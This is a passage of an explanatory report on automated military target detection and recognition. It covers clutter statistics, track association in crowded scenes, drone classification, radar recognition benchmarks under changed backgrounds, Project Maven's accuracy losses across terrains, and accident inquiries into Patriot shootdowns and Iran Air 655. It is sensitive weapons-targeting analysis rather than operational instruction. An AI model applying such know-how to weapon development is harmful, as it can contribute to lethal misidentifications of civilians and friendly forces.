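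A common model for such clutter is the K-distribution, in which the local average power itself varies at random and the echo fluctuates around it. *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter* (2022) describes a shape parameter, ν (nu), that controls how spiky the clutter is, with lower values meaning more spikes. When ν is 0.5, the false alarm probability is:

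*P(false alarm) = exp(−√(2T/μ))*

A threshold that gives one false alarm in a million under the exponential model gives about one in 190 under this one, although the mean clutter power is the same. An adaptive threshold based on the local average does not prevent the increase, because the average has not changed. Restoring the one-in-a-million rate would require raising the threshold from 13.8 to about 95 times the mean, and a target would need to return almost seven times as much power to exceed it.

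According to Weinberg, detectors designed for low-resolution radar failed to hold the false alarm rate in high-resolution sea clutter and also lost many detections. Newer designs hold the rate exactly for several families of spiky distributions, but only if the real clutter belongs to the family the design assumes. *Sea Clutter Distribution Modeling* (2018) points out that the distribution usually varies with the environment, so a detector that assumes one fixed model will perform worse when conditions change.

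Open ocean is therefore harder for a sensor than its lack of obstacles suggests. A close-in gun such as the Phalanx still has some protection against mistaking waves for targets, because breaking waves approach the ship much more slowly than missiles do. Speed is less useful to a system looking for small boats, which move slowly among the waves.

### How crowding confuses tracks

The simplest way to match detections with tracks is to predict where each object will be at the next scan and take the nearest return. This works only if no other return is closer to the prediction than the object's own.

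Suppose the true return misses the prediction by a random error with standard deviation *s* on each axis, and false returns lie at random with density *D* per square kilometre. Here a false return is any return that does not come from the tracked object, so *D* is not the false target density of the search model. The true return lies at distance *r* with probability density (r/s²) exp(−r²/2s²), and the chance that no false return lies closer is exp(−πDr²). Multiplying the two and integrating over all distances gives the chance of taking the right return:

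*P(right return) = ∫ (r/s²) exp(−r²/2s² − πDr²) dr = 1/(1 + 2πDs²)*

*Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters* (Li and Bar-Shalom, 1996) derives a more general formula that allows for missed detections, which reduces to this one when the radar always detects the object. The table uses an error of 0.1 km on each axis. The last column assumes that the errors at successive updates are independent.

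| False returns per square km | Right return at one update | Right return at all ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 94% |
| 1 | 94% | 54% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.8% |

The chance of success depends on the density of false returns multiplied by the square of the error, so halving the error helps as much as removing three-quarters of the false returns. An accurate radar that updates often can therefore work in crowded conditions where a slower one would fail.

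The software does not always lose the object after a single wrong return, because that return was close to the prediction. But the errors are not independent, because a wrong return pulls the next prediction away from the object and makes another mistake more likely. Li and Bar-Shalom also show that while the software is losing a track, its calculated accuracy usually differs greatly from its real accuracy. It treats every return it takes as correct, so its error estimate can stay small as the track drifts away, giving no warning to later steps that rely on it.

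Missed detections make crowding worse. Trackers normally ignore returns outside a gate, which is a region around the object's predicted position. Suppose the radar detects the object 70 per cent of the time and the gate includes 99 per cent of its returns. Under Li and Bar-Shalom's formulas, the chance of taking a wrong return is about 1 per cent at 0.1 false returns per square kilometre. At 10 per square kilometre it is 55 per cent, because when the radar misses the object there is nearly always something else in the gate. For a gate of this kind, Bojilov's *Nearest Neighbour Criterion* calculates that the chance of a correct match is 78.5 per cent with one false return in the gate, 66 per cent with two and 57 per cent with three. Simulations with 100,000 runs for each case gave almost identical figures.

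Better software can match all the tracks and returns in a scan jointly, so that two tracks cannot claim the same return. Mori, Chang and colleagues, in *Tracking Performance Evaluation*, studied the limits of this approach for ballistic missile defence, where sensors must follow many closely spaced objects. They found that the chance of a correct match is approximately:

*P(correct match) = exp(−π(β + 2β_FA)s²)*

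In this formula, β (beta) is the density of tracked objects and β_FA is the density of false alarms. With ten tracked objects per square kilometre, no false alarms and the same error of 0.1 km, the best joint match is right about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the nearest return. A false alarm lowers the chance of a correct match twice as much as another tracked object does, because a tracked object's return must also fit its own track. In simulations of a hundred objects, the formula was accurate until the chance of a correct match fell to about a half, below which it somewhat underestimated that chance.

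Mori and colleagues judged trackers by the purity of their tracks, the share of a track's returns that came from one object. They chose this measure because telling warheads from other objects required repeated measurements of the same object. Their simulations showed that the density around each object matters more than the average density of the whole group, so objects in the middle of a cluster are mixed up more often than those at its edge. If two objects are so close that the sensor merges them into a single return, no matching method can separate them in that scan.

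### Keeping several explanations open

A tracker can avoid an early mistake by waiting to decide which returns came from which objects. Multiple-hypothesis tracking software keeps several possible explanations and scores each one as new data arrive. When two aircraft cross, it may be unclear for a few seconds which returns belong to which aircraft. Once they separate, one explanation fits much better than the others, and the software can choose it and correct the tracks.

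Multiple-hypothesis tracking requires more computation and delays decisions. Five objects and five returns allow 120 pairings in one scan, and over ten scans there are about 6 × 10²⁰ combinations, even without missed detections or false alarms. Coraluppi, in *Fundamentals and Advances in Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking*, explains that practical systems must discard most hypotheses and settle on a single explanation within a limited time. If the software discards the correct hypothesis before the decisive data arrive, it makes the same kind of mistake as a simpler tracker. Waiting longer reduces that risk, but a ship's defences may have only seconds before a missile arrives, and waiting leaves a supervisor less time to intervene.

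A method that needs less computation weights every return in the gate by how likely it is to be the right one, then updates the track with the weighted average. Bar-Shalom (1975) found a notable improvement over the nearest-return method in a problem where following every possible track would have required too much computation. But when two objects are close together, averaging may place the track between them, where it matches neither object.

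All these methods need an estimate of how many false returns to expect. Coraluppi's version uses an average number per scan and assumes that the count follows a Poisson distribution, as it would for randomly scattered points. That assumption is reasonable in many settings, but a flock of birds or a line of breaking waves produces returns in clusters. If the real density of false returns is much higher than the software's estimate, its scoring will favour explanations that count clutter as a real object.

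### Small drones among birds

Small drones combine these problems because they reflect radar weakly and often fly low, near trees and buildings. *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking using Raw Radar* (2026) notes that the usual Doppler filters may fail to separate drones from clutter because the drones often move slowly relative to their surroundings. Lowering the detection threshold to find them also means detecting many more birds.

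*A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports 24-hour recordings from a Thales Gamekeeper, a radar built to find small drones, at each of several sites in Britain and France. The radar watched a quarter-circle out to 7.5 kilometres. Its average ranged from about 6,500 tracks an hour at a national airport to about 11,200 in an area of towns, countryside and major roads, and some hours exceeded 15,000. Nobody had independent records of what every object was, but the heights, speeds and positions indicated that the tracks came from real things, such as birds and cars, rather than software errors.

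At 10,000 tracks an hour, a classifier that wrongly labels one non-drone in a thousand as a drone would raise ten false alerts an hour, or 240 a day. To keep false alerts to one a day, it could make that mistake only once in 240,000 tracks. The search model's base rate problem therefore arises even when no enemy is trying to confuse the radar.

The most useful clue for telling drones from birds is the micro-Doppler signature, the pattern of small frequency shifts that spinning rotors or beating wings add to an echo. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) lists it among the features that help distinguish the two, since their echoes are similar in strength. *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024) notes that birds, insects and drones may also have nearly the same speeds and flight paths, and that micro-Doppler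 separates them only if the sensor's frequency resolution is fine enough.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, the rotor signature is 15 to 20 decibels weaker than the echo from the drone's body, or between about a thirtieth and a hundredth of the power. A radar can therefore detect a drone at a distance where it cannot detect the rotors. White (2023) notes that a low-frequency radar may measure no micro-Doppler from small drones at long range, which leads to more false alarms from birds and more missed drones. Towns add a further difficulty, because roof fans and air-conditioning units also have rotating blades.

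Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to these harder cases. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the figures often come from simulations or from trials with strong signals, which makes it difficult to judge how a classifier would perform in realistic conditions. *μDopplerTag*, published in January 2026, still describes small drones as a challenge for radar and proposes passive tags that would give them a recognisable signature. Like IFF, the tags could identify only drones that cooperate.

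Another approach avoids making a firm decision in each scan about whether a target is present. The 2026 paper on raw radar signals describes tracking objects from the unthresholded data, so that a weak echo can count as a target if it persists along a plausible path. Ahmad and colleagues say that combining detection, tracking and classification in this way substantially improves performance against small drones. But a bird's echo also persists along a plausible path, so the method is better at suppressing random clutter than at telling birds from drones.

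### Places nobody has measured

The formulas show how errors grow with clutter power, spikiness and crowding, but using them requires values for all three. An adaptive threshold measures local clutter power as it operates, but not how often extreme echoes occur, which designers have to infer from recordings made elsewhere.

Even a long recording may contain too few false alarms to estimate their rate accurately. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, a million independent clutter samples contain one false alarm on average. Estimating the rate to within about 10 per cent takes roughly a hundred million samples, all collected before the wind or the sea changes. *Sea Clutter Distribution Modeling* suggests estimating the clutter distribution directly from data instead of assuming a formula, but data are scarcest for the strong echoes that cause false alarms.

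Schachter, who tested hundreds of detection algorithms on tens of thousands of images, concludes that nobody can collect enough data to cover all possible targets and backgrounds. An engineer with recordings from one coast can calculate how the false alarm rate would change off another coast if spikes were twice as common there, but needs a recording from the second coast to find out whether they are.

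## Recognition tests: what happens when the background, weather or crowding changes

Recognition tests can provide the comparison between places that theory lacks, because testers can run the same software on images from each place and count its mistakes. The most informative tests change one thing at a time, such as the background or the brightness of the clutter. A fall in accuracy then measures the effect of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. Radar images of military vehicles suit such controlled changes. For cameras, the best-known military figures come from moving American software between desert, jungle and snow, which changed many things at once.

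### Learning the background

Researchers who work on recognising vehicles in radar images have long relied on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a data set from a US military programme of the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes received along an aircraft's path into a detailed picture of the ground. Each image is 128 by 128 pixels and shows a single vehicle. The usual tests cover ten classes, mostly Soviet-designed armoured vehicles, along with a military truck and a bulldozer.

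*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes two kinds of test. In one, called "standard operating conditions", the recogniser trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then classifies images of the same vehicles taken at 15 degrees. The full version has 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. Eight of the ten classes contain only one physical vehicle, so the test mostly measures whether software can recognise an individual vehicle from almost the same angle as in training.

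Tests under "extended operating conditions" are harder. The radar may point down at up to 45 degrees, the vehicle may have its turret turned or carry different equipment, or something may hide part of it. Researchers also degrade the images by computer, for instance by adding random noise, covering 10 to 50 per cent of the vehicle or coarsening the resolution from 0.3 to 0.7 metres. None of the five most-cited extended tests moves the vehicles to different ground.

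This omission matters because the backgrounds in MSTAR images are strongly correlated. According to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, recognisers can score highly even when the vehicle is missing from the scene. A neural network learns whatever patterns help it predict the label in training. If every picture of one tank shows the same patch of field, the field predicts the label as well as the tank does. This shortcut also works on test images that show the same field, but it fails elsewhere.

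Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard MSTAR test and more than 33 of the extended one, so accuracy figures from two papers may come from different tests. Developers also know the test images in advance and can adjust a method until it does well on them. A high MSTAR score is therefore weak evidence of how well the same software would recognize the same tank in another field.

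### Changing only the background

In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the background directly. They used SAMPLE, a successor to MSTAR that pairs 1,345 measured MSTAR images of ten vehicles with images simulated from computer models of the vehicles at matching viewing angles. They trained recognisers only on simulated images, including artificially varied copies, and tested them on the measured ones. They then cut each vehicle and its radar shadow out of the measured image and pasted them onto MSTAR recordings of other countryside and towns. The vehicle stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the new surroundings or from flaws in the cutting and pasting.

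The team compared four recognisers. DANN is a general method for making a network ignore differences between data sets. CFA trains a network to extract the same features from a vehicle whatever clutter surrounds it. HDANet and the team's own IRASNet are both designed to suppress clutter inside the network. The table gives their accuracy on the original images, on the new backgrounds, and on the original images with the clutter made brighter. The last column is an estimate of how much of each network's decision came from the clutter.

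| Recogniser | Original background | New background | Clutter power doubled | Influence of clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 91.5% | 86.5% | 64.5% | 36% |
| CFA | 86.2% | 84.7% | 45.1% | 28% |
| HDANet | 88.9% | 87.7% | 62.5% | 20% |
| IRASNet | 96.0% | 93.4% | 70.4% | 6% |

New backgrounds lowered the four recognisers' accuracy by between 1.2 and 5 percentage points. DANN's error rate rose from 8.6 to 13.5 per cent, an increase of more than half. The losses are smaller than MSTAR's flaws might suggest, probably because the recognisers had already been through one change of background, as the simulated training images had different clutter from the measured ones. DANN and ResNet, a standard image network, both scored 99.9 per cent on simulated images but only 91 and 94 per cent respectively on measured ones. A network that had memorised the fields in MSTAR's own images would probably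 have lost more accuracy when the background changed.

The smallest losses are also too small to measure reliably. HDANet's 1.2-point loss is 16 images out of 1,345. Jang and colleagues report two scores for HDANet on the original backgrounds that differ by two points, and two for DANN on the new backgrounds that differ by nearly three. The experiment therefore supports a loss of a few points on new backgrounds but does not establish which recogniser handles them best.

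Jang and colleagues tried removing the background by training and testing on only the vehicle and its shadow. Accuracy on measured images fell by more than 20 points, to about 70 per cent for both DANN and ResNet. They attribute the drop to the software that cuts out the vehicle, which loses part of it when the vehicle barely stands out from the ground. The drop could also mean that the networks had relied on the background, but their other results support the first explanation. When they cut the vehicles out of the images with new backgrounds, accuracy fell further, to 62 per cent for DANN and 59 per cent for ResNet, although the networks should have seen almost no background. Clutter therefore also affects the separation of a vehicle from its surroundings, which is itself a recognition task.

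### Brighter clutter does more harm

In another test, Jang and colleagues kept the original scenery but changed its brightness in steps, so that the signal-to-clutter ratio ranged from 3 decibels below the original to 3 above. A fall of 3 decibels, equivalent to doubling the clutter power, lowered the recognisers' scores by 26 to 41 points, many times the loss from new scenery. Mean clutter power therefore seems to matter for recognition as well as detection, at least for networks trained at a single contrast, as these were.

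Suppressing clutter inside the network gave little protection when the clutter brightened. IRASNet drew only 6 per cent of its decisions from clutter, compared with 36 per cent for DANN, but it still lost 25.6 points, while DANN lost 26.9. IRASNet did best at the lower contrast mainly because it started from a higher score. HDANet also lost 3.2 points when the clutter darkened, which should have made the vehicles easier to see. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that HDANet still relied on clutter.

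A recogniser that ignores the surrounding ground may still depend on the terrain through the vehicle's shadow, which accounted for 27 to 38 per cent of the influence on the four networks' decisions. Radar shadows help to distinguish vehicles because their outlines follow the vehicle's shape. But a shadow is visible only where the ground around it returns an echo, and slopes and bushes distort it. The experiment left out these effects because it pasted each vehicle onto new ground with its original shadow, so it probably underestimates how much actually moving a vehicle to new ground would impair recognition.

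### Cameras in desert, jungle and snow

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme launched in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that software marks possible targets in satellite or drone images with boxes on a screen, which analysts then check. Maven's accuracy figures therefore describe software that helps people make decisions, not a weapon that fires on its own.

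A week into its first combat trials, Maven's software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. The figure people now quote most often is lower and comes from a Bloomberg report of February 2024, excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the training data came mainly from deserts and that accuracy fell in other environments.

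Accounts of the same Bloomberg report differ about the conditions in which Maven performed worst. In March 2026, Air Force Times wrote that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *‘We want to use it for everything’* links that figure to desert such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, and lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as separate difficulties. The figure is good evidence that Maven did badly in some conditions, but it does not show how much snow alone reduced accuracy.

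Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a 2026 book on Maven, describes even larger effects of moving the software. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty ground. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson said that the software also failed in Ukraine, where it could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, which analysts needed to assess damage. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

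A 40-point loss is far larger than the few points Jang and colleagues measured when they changed only the background. The Philippines had different objects as well as greener scenery, and Ukraine combined snow, unfamiliar tanks and battle damage. These figures therefore do not show how much of the loss came from the background. They are more realistic than the laboratory result, though, because a system that moves to a new place normally encounters all these changes together.

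A change of sensor or viewing angle can have a similar effect. A 2021 Defense One article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes an experimental American recogniser that did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile from one angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor and it had to find several missiles from a different angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Raising the confidence threshold, the usual safeguard, works less well when the software gives high scores to its mistakes too. Those scores could also mislead an operator who uses them to decide which labels to check.

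### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The published accounts of Maven's accuracy do not give a false alarm rate, which limits what anyone can infer about safety. A reported fall in accuracy to 30 per cent could accompany either a small or a large rise in false attacks. For the munition over open desert in the earlier example, the chance of recognising a real target might fall from 70 to 30 per cent after a move. If it still attacks 1 per cent of the false targets it meets, its chance of hitting the real target falls from 68 to 29 per cent, while its chance of a false attack rises only from 3 to 4 per cent. If the new surroundings also make it attack 10 per cent of false targets, its chance of a false attack rises to 34 per cent.

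Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to work out how to measure accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline. The later comparison with the 18th Airborne Corps provided one, showing that people failed to identify 16 per cent of objects correctly. But comparing percentages doesn't account for the amount of territory searched. Software can search far more than analysts can, so it may find more targets overall despite a lower success rate, and it may also produce many more false labels.

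The 60 per cent figure, from 2024, is also almost three years old, and image recognition has improved since then. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of military exercises in 2023 and 2024. Manson describes a successful recent demonstration of software that recognises a Chinese destroyer, but says that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". Neither gives a newer figure for recognition accuracy.

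### Crowding, occlusion and camouflage

The radar benchmarks contain almost no evidence about crowding, because each MSTAR or SAMPLE image shows one vehicle. A second vehicle beside the first would add strong echoes to what the recogniser has learned to treat as background. The brightness experiment suggests this could do more harm than different scenery would, although random ground clutter is only a rough substitute for a neighbouring truck. The Air Force test increased the number of missiles in view but also changed the sensor and the angle, so the effect of the extra missiles is unknown.

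Tests of occlusion, in which something hides part of the target, have a similar weakness. Covering up to half of a vehicle by computer shows how much accuracy depends on seeing all of it, but it doesn't reproduce the echoes a real tree adds in front of the vehicle, or the way branches may join the vehicle's outline to the surrounding vegetation. For cameras at sea, the obstruction can be on the lens. Manson told The Wire China that a drop of ocean spray can disrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera. A second camera would help, since the drop is unlikely to cover both lenses, but not in fog, which affects both.

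Camouflage, unlike clutter, is designed to defeat recognition. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Testing on a random sample of backgrounds would probably underestimate this problem, since vehicle crews choose the few positions where they are hardest to see.

### When haze matters more than clutter

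Clutter is not always the main obstacle. In *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection*, Cañas and Kerekes (2026) simulated a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of visible and near-infrared light, flying at an altitude of 10 kilometres. Every material reflects these bands in its own proportions, so software can look for a material even when the object is smaller than one pixel. The targets were seven materials, such as green felt and red wood, and the backgrounds represented forest, town, countryside and desert.

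Cañas and Kerekes first varied seven properties of the scene, the atmosphere and the sensor to find which most affected detection. They then ran 28,000 scenarios to find where detection begins to fall sharply as one property gets worse. They scored each of these points by how abruptly the decline began and how far detection then fell.

| Property | Range where the main falls began | Highest scores |
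|---|---|---|
| Visibility through haze | 2–6 km | about 0.7 |
| Share of the pixel the target fills | 15–35% | about 0.55 |
| Frequency of extreme background values | 3–5 "degrees of freedom" | about 0.3 |

The last row describes the background statistically. Most patches of ground look little like the target material, but a few match it well by chance, and a lower number of degrees of freedom means these matches are more common. They have the same effect as spikes in sea clutter. In the simulation, they became the main limit on detection only when the air was clear and the target filled more than half of its pixel. In hazy conditions, the haze limited detection more than the chance matches did, because it reduces the light that reaches the camera from the target, and changing the detection threshold cannot recover the lost information.

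Only the background's rare extremes came last in the ranking. Its average appearance is a separate aspect of clutter, and the contrast between that average and the target material was among the four strongest influences. The second stage of the study varied this contrast but did not rank it against the other three. Contrast can depend heavily on the place. On Cañas and Kerekes's measure, grey felt stands out two and a half times as strongly in desert as in forest, while green felt stands out about equally in both.

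The simulation also modelled the ground as a statistical mixture of materials such as grass, soil and concrete, without separate objects that resemble the target. It can therefore show that haze hides targets, but not how often the software would mistake a farmer's green tarpaulin for a military one. Cañas and Kerekes caution that the ranges apply to their sensor and assumed conditions, and the ranking would differ for radar, which can penetrate haze. For a camera like theirs, detection may be harder in dusty air over an empty desert than in clear air over a town.

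Their choice of score is relevant to other tests too. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by plotting its detection rate against its false alarm rate and measuring the area under the curve. In an example from Cañas and Kerekes, three detectors have areas between 0.9 and 1.0, so they look almost equally good. When the score gives more weight to very low false alarm rates, the same detectors range from 0.27 to 0.90. A system that searches a large area for a rare target has to work at those low rates, so the usual score can hide the differences that matter most.

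### What better training recovers

Retraining on images from the new place helps, but it takes time. According to Manson in The Wire China, Maven's team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv, and the companies that supplied the algorithms retrained them. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent then started to recover. Training one algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Maven's first labellers were military volunteers whose work was inconsistent, and the agency that oversees part of the project now has a 700-million-dollar contract for labelling alone.

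Manson adds that all the software trained in the desert or in the Philippines failed quickly in the snow. Training on varied data may help if it includes conditions like those the system will meet, but developers have to guess what those will be. In the first days of a war, few images may exist of an enemy's vehicles in the local terrain and season. Analysts can stop relying on software that performs badly while developers retrain it, but a weapon already in flight has only the training it had at launch.

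Simulation can supply images that nobody has collected. In the SAMPLE tests, ten ordinary networks trained only on simulated radar images and altered copies of them scored between 83.5 and 93.8 per cent on measured images. Jang and colleagues also tested seven general-purpose methods for handling unfamiliar data, which scored between 90.6 and 93 per cent, no better than the best ordinary network. IRASNet, which was trained using outlines of the vehicle and its shadow in every training image, reached 96.7 per cent.

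These results show that simulated data can replace much of the measured data when engineers know exactly which ten vehicles will appear. Each vehicle needs an accurate computer model, which is feasible for a known tank but much harder for all the vans, tractors and improvised trucks in a region. The tests therefore support simulation more for recognising targets than for rejecting false ones.

A larger network can be less accurate than a smaller one when the viewing angle is unfamiliar. Jang and colleagues tested two versions of the ResNet network, one with 18 layers and one with 50. When the measured images came from a viewing angle missing from the training set, the 18-layer version scored 96.3 per cent and the 50-layer version 92.6 per cent. When training and test angles matched, the 50-layer version scored higher, at 93.8 per cent compared with 91.3.

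Another approach is to adapt a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, to military images. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, include such models among the most promising developments but write that the potential of AI for radar images "remains locked". Radar images record how objects scatter microwaves and often look nothing like photographs, so methods developed for ordinary images need adapting. Zhou and colleagues call for larger data sets and fairer, more comprehensive benchmarks. Until researchers have these, they will find it difficult to tell how much of a pretrained model's advantage would remain in unfamiliar environments.

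Maven now also includes large language models. CSIS says they help analysts find patterns in thousands of detections made by computer vision models. Used this way, they may help people notice a doubtful label, but they cannot find an object that the vision software missed.

### From images to square kilometres

Zhou and colleagues divide radar target recognition into three stages. Pre-screening discards areas that obviously contain no target, discrimination separates the remaining candidates into targets and false alarms, and classification assigns each target to a class. MSTAR and SAMPLE tests normally measure only classification. They use images already cropped around a vehicle, so the scores don't count the targets that the earlier stages would have missed or the bushes they would have mistaken for targets.

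These tests also usually show the recogniser only the classes it has learned. It has to label every vehicle as one of the ten, so a test that shows only those ten does not measure what it would do with a school bus. The tests also count errors that may matter little to safety. Mistaking one model of enemy tank for another lowers the score as much as mistaking the truck for a tank, although the first error might not change which vehicle a weapon attacks.

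A low error rate per image can still produce many false declarations over a large area. At a resolution of one foot, an MSTAR image covers a square of at most about 39 metres on a side, so 50 square kilometres contain at least 33,000 such squares. Software that wrongly declared a target in one empty square per thousand would make about 33 false declarations in that area. To match the desert example's average of 0.05 false declarations over 50 square kilometres, it could err in only one square out of about 660,000. A test with 3,203 images is far too small to demonstrate such a low rate, even if none of the images contained a vehicle.

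Pre-screening would remove most of the squares before classification, so the classifier would not need to be as accurate. But the classifier's error rate on the remaining squares would probably be higher, because pre-screening keeps the parts of the background that look most like targets. Multiplying a benchmark's error rate by the number of candidates would then underestimate the number of false declarations. The captive flights that Jacques recommends avoid this problem by running the whole system over uncropped ground.

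For video cameras, errors per frame do not convert directly into errors per hour, because the system can falsely declare the same rock a target in every frame while it stays in view. The harm depends on how many different objects the system would attack, which the error rate per frame does not determine.

Accuracy tests also don't measure whether the label is the right thing to look for. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three people inside died, and the survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A benchmark for vehicle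 detection would count Maven's label as correct whichever account is true.

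## Accident inquiries: air and missile defences in crowded skies and waters

Recognition tests leave out the crew, the radio links, the orders in force and other aircraft. Accident investigators have to consider all of these, and there is a long public record of accidents involving air and missile defences. The inquiry into the American Patriot system in Iraq is especially useful because it reports both the number of errors and the approximate number of opportunities for error.

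### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

A Patriot battery tracks airborne objects by radar and fires interceptor missiles at those it identifies as threats. Its designers originally intended it to shoot down aircraft, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving its performance against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot defended against ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also protect their own batteries from anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

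The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated how the system performed. Its full report is classified, but a public summary gives the main figures. The United States deployed up to 40 fire units and four allied countries deployed another 22. These units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

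Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft in the same 30 days. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. Two days later, SpaceNews reports, a battery locked its radar on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. The following week, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Patriot units had classified one of the two aircraft they shot down as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

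Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during those 30 days, so Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have about a 95 per cent chance of ending without a friendly aircraft being shot down. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from only two shootdowns. If they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 5,700 flights to one in 170,000.

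The figure per flight does not measure how often a Patriot unit misidentified an aircraft it was watching, because some flights passed many batteries and others passed none. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If each of 60 units had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, or one shootdown for every 1.2 million.

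The Board's summary describes eleven objects that Patriots engaged, of which two (18 per cent) were friendly. The true share may differ somewhat, since the Board's list of briefings mentions volleys numbered up to 15 without giving their targets. Both this share and the low error rate can be correct because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles, which is the base rate effect described earlier.

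### A protocol for a different war

The Board concluded that the Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. If dozens of missiles arrive within minutes, a crew that checks each one manually will let some through.

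In Iraq, a missile arrived about once every three days, while there were some 1,370 friendly flights a day. If an enemy had instead fired 200 missiles during a period with only 500 friendly flights, the same rate of error per flight would be expected to result in Patriots shooting down 0.02 friendly aircraft, and the time saved by automatic operation could have allowed them to stop many missiles. The same protocol could therefore be a reasonable choice in one war and a bad one in another, even with the same radar and software.

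Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, argued in *Patriot plane postmortem* (2003) that the coalition controlled the air, so almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. A crew that applied this knowledge would never have fired at an aircraft. But Patriot units had already misclassified the two jets as missiles. Control of the air was no reason to ignore an incoming missile, so the most useful fact about the environment seemed irrelevant.

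IFF should have caught the error, but the encrypted military version, Mode IV, performed very poorly. The Board noted that many training exercises had revealed the problem before the accident, and it was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it.

Batteries also had little outside information to check their own against. The Board found that the links for sharing tracks among Patriots, radar aircraft and Aegis warships were "simply not there". A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak. MIT Technology Review reports that the Board also criticised the United States for deploying too many batteries because of flawed intelligence about Iraq's strength, though the Board's public summary does not include this criticism. If the criticism is right, the surplus batteries increased the risk, since each battery watching the same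 sky had its own chance of misidentifying the same aircraft.

The Board recommended repairing Mode IV, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support them. It expected future wars to be harder still, because Patriots would have to defend against missiles and aircraft at the same time.

It is less certain why the software classified aircraft as missiles. The Board wrote that investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes, and an Army briefing that Government Executive described in July 2003 did not explicitly name any. A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss concluded that the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad and that the aircraft's IFF had probably lost power. Other analysts suspected interference or confusion between radars. Batteries close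 together may produce false or duplicate tracks, and software that combines these tracks wrongly may calculate a path for a missile that does not exist.

The second explanation fits the F/A-18 better, because an aircraft does not normally fly like a ballistic missile. The two explanations require different remedies. Narrower recognition criteria might have saved the Tornado, but they would not remove a false track whose calculated path matches a real missile's. Without complete recordings, nobody can confirm from public evidence which remedy would have protected the F/A-18.

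### Iran Air Flight 655

The Board's call for more human control assumes that operators will judge the situation better than the software. The crew of the USS Vincennes had that control on 3 July 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes was a cruiser equipped with Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew reported. The table draws on the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

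| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode III code 6760 only | Mode II code 1100 as well, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
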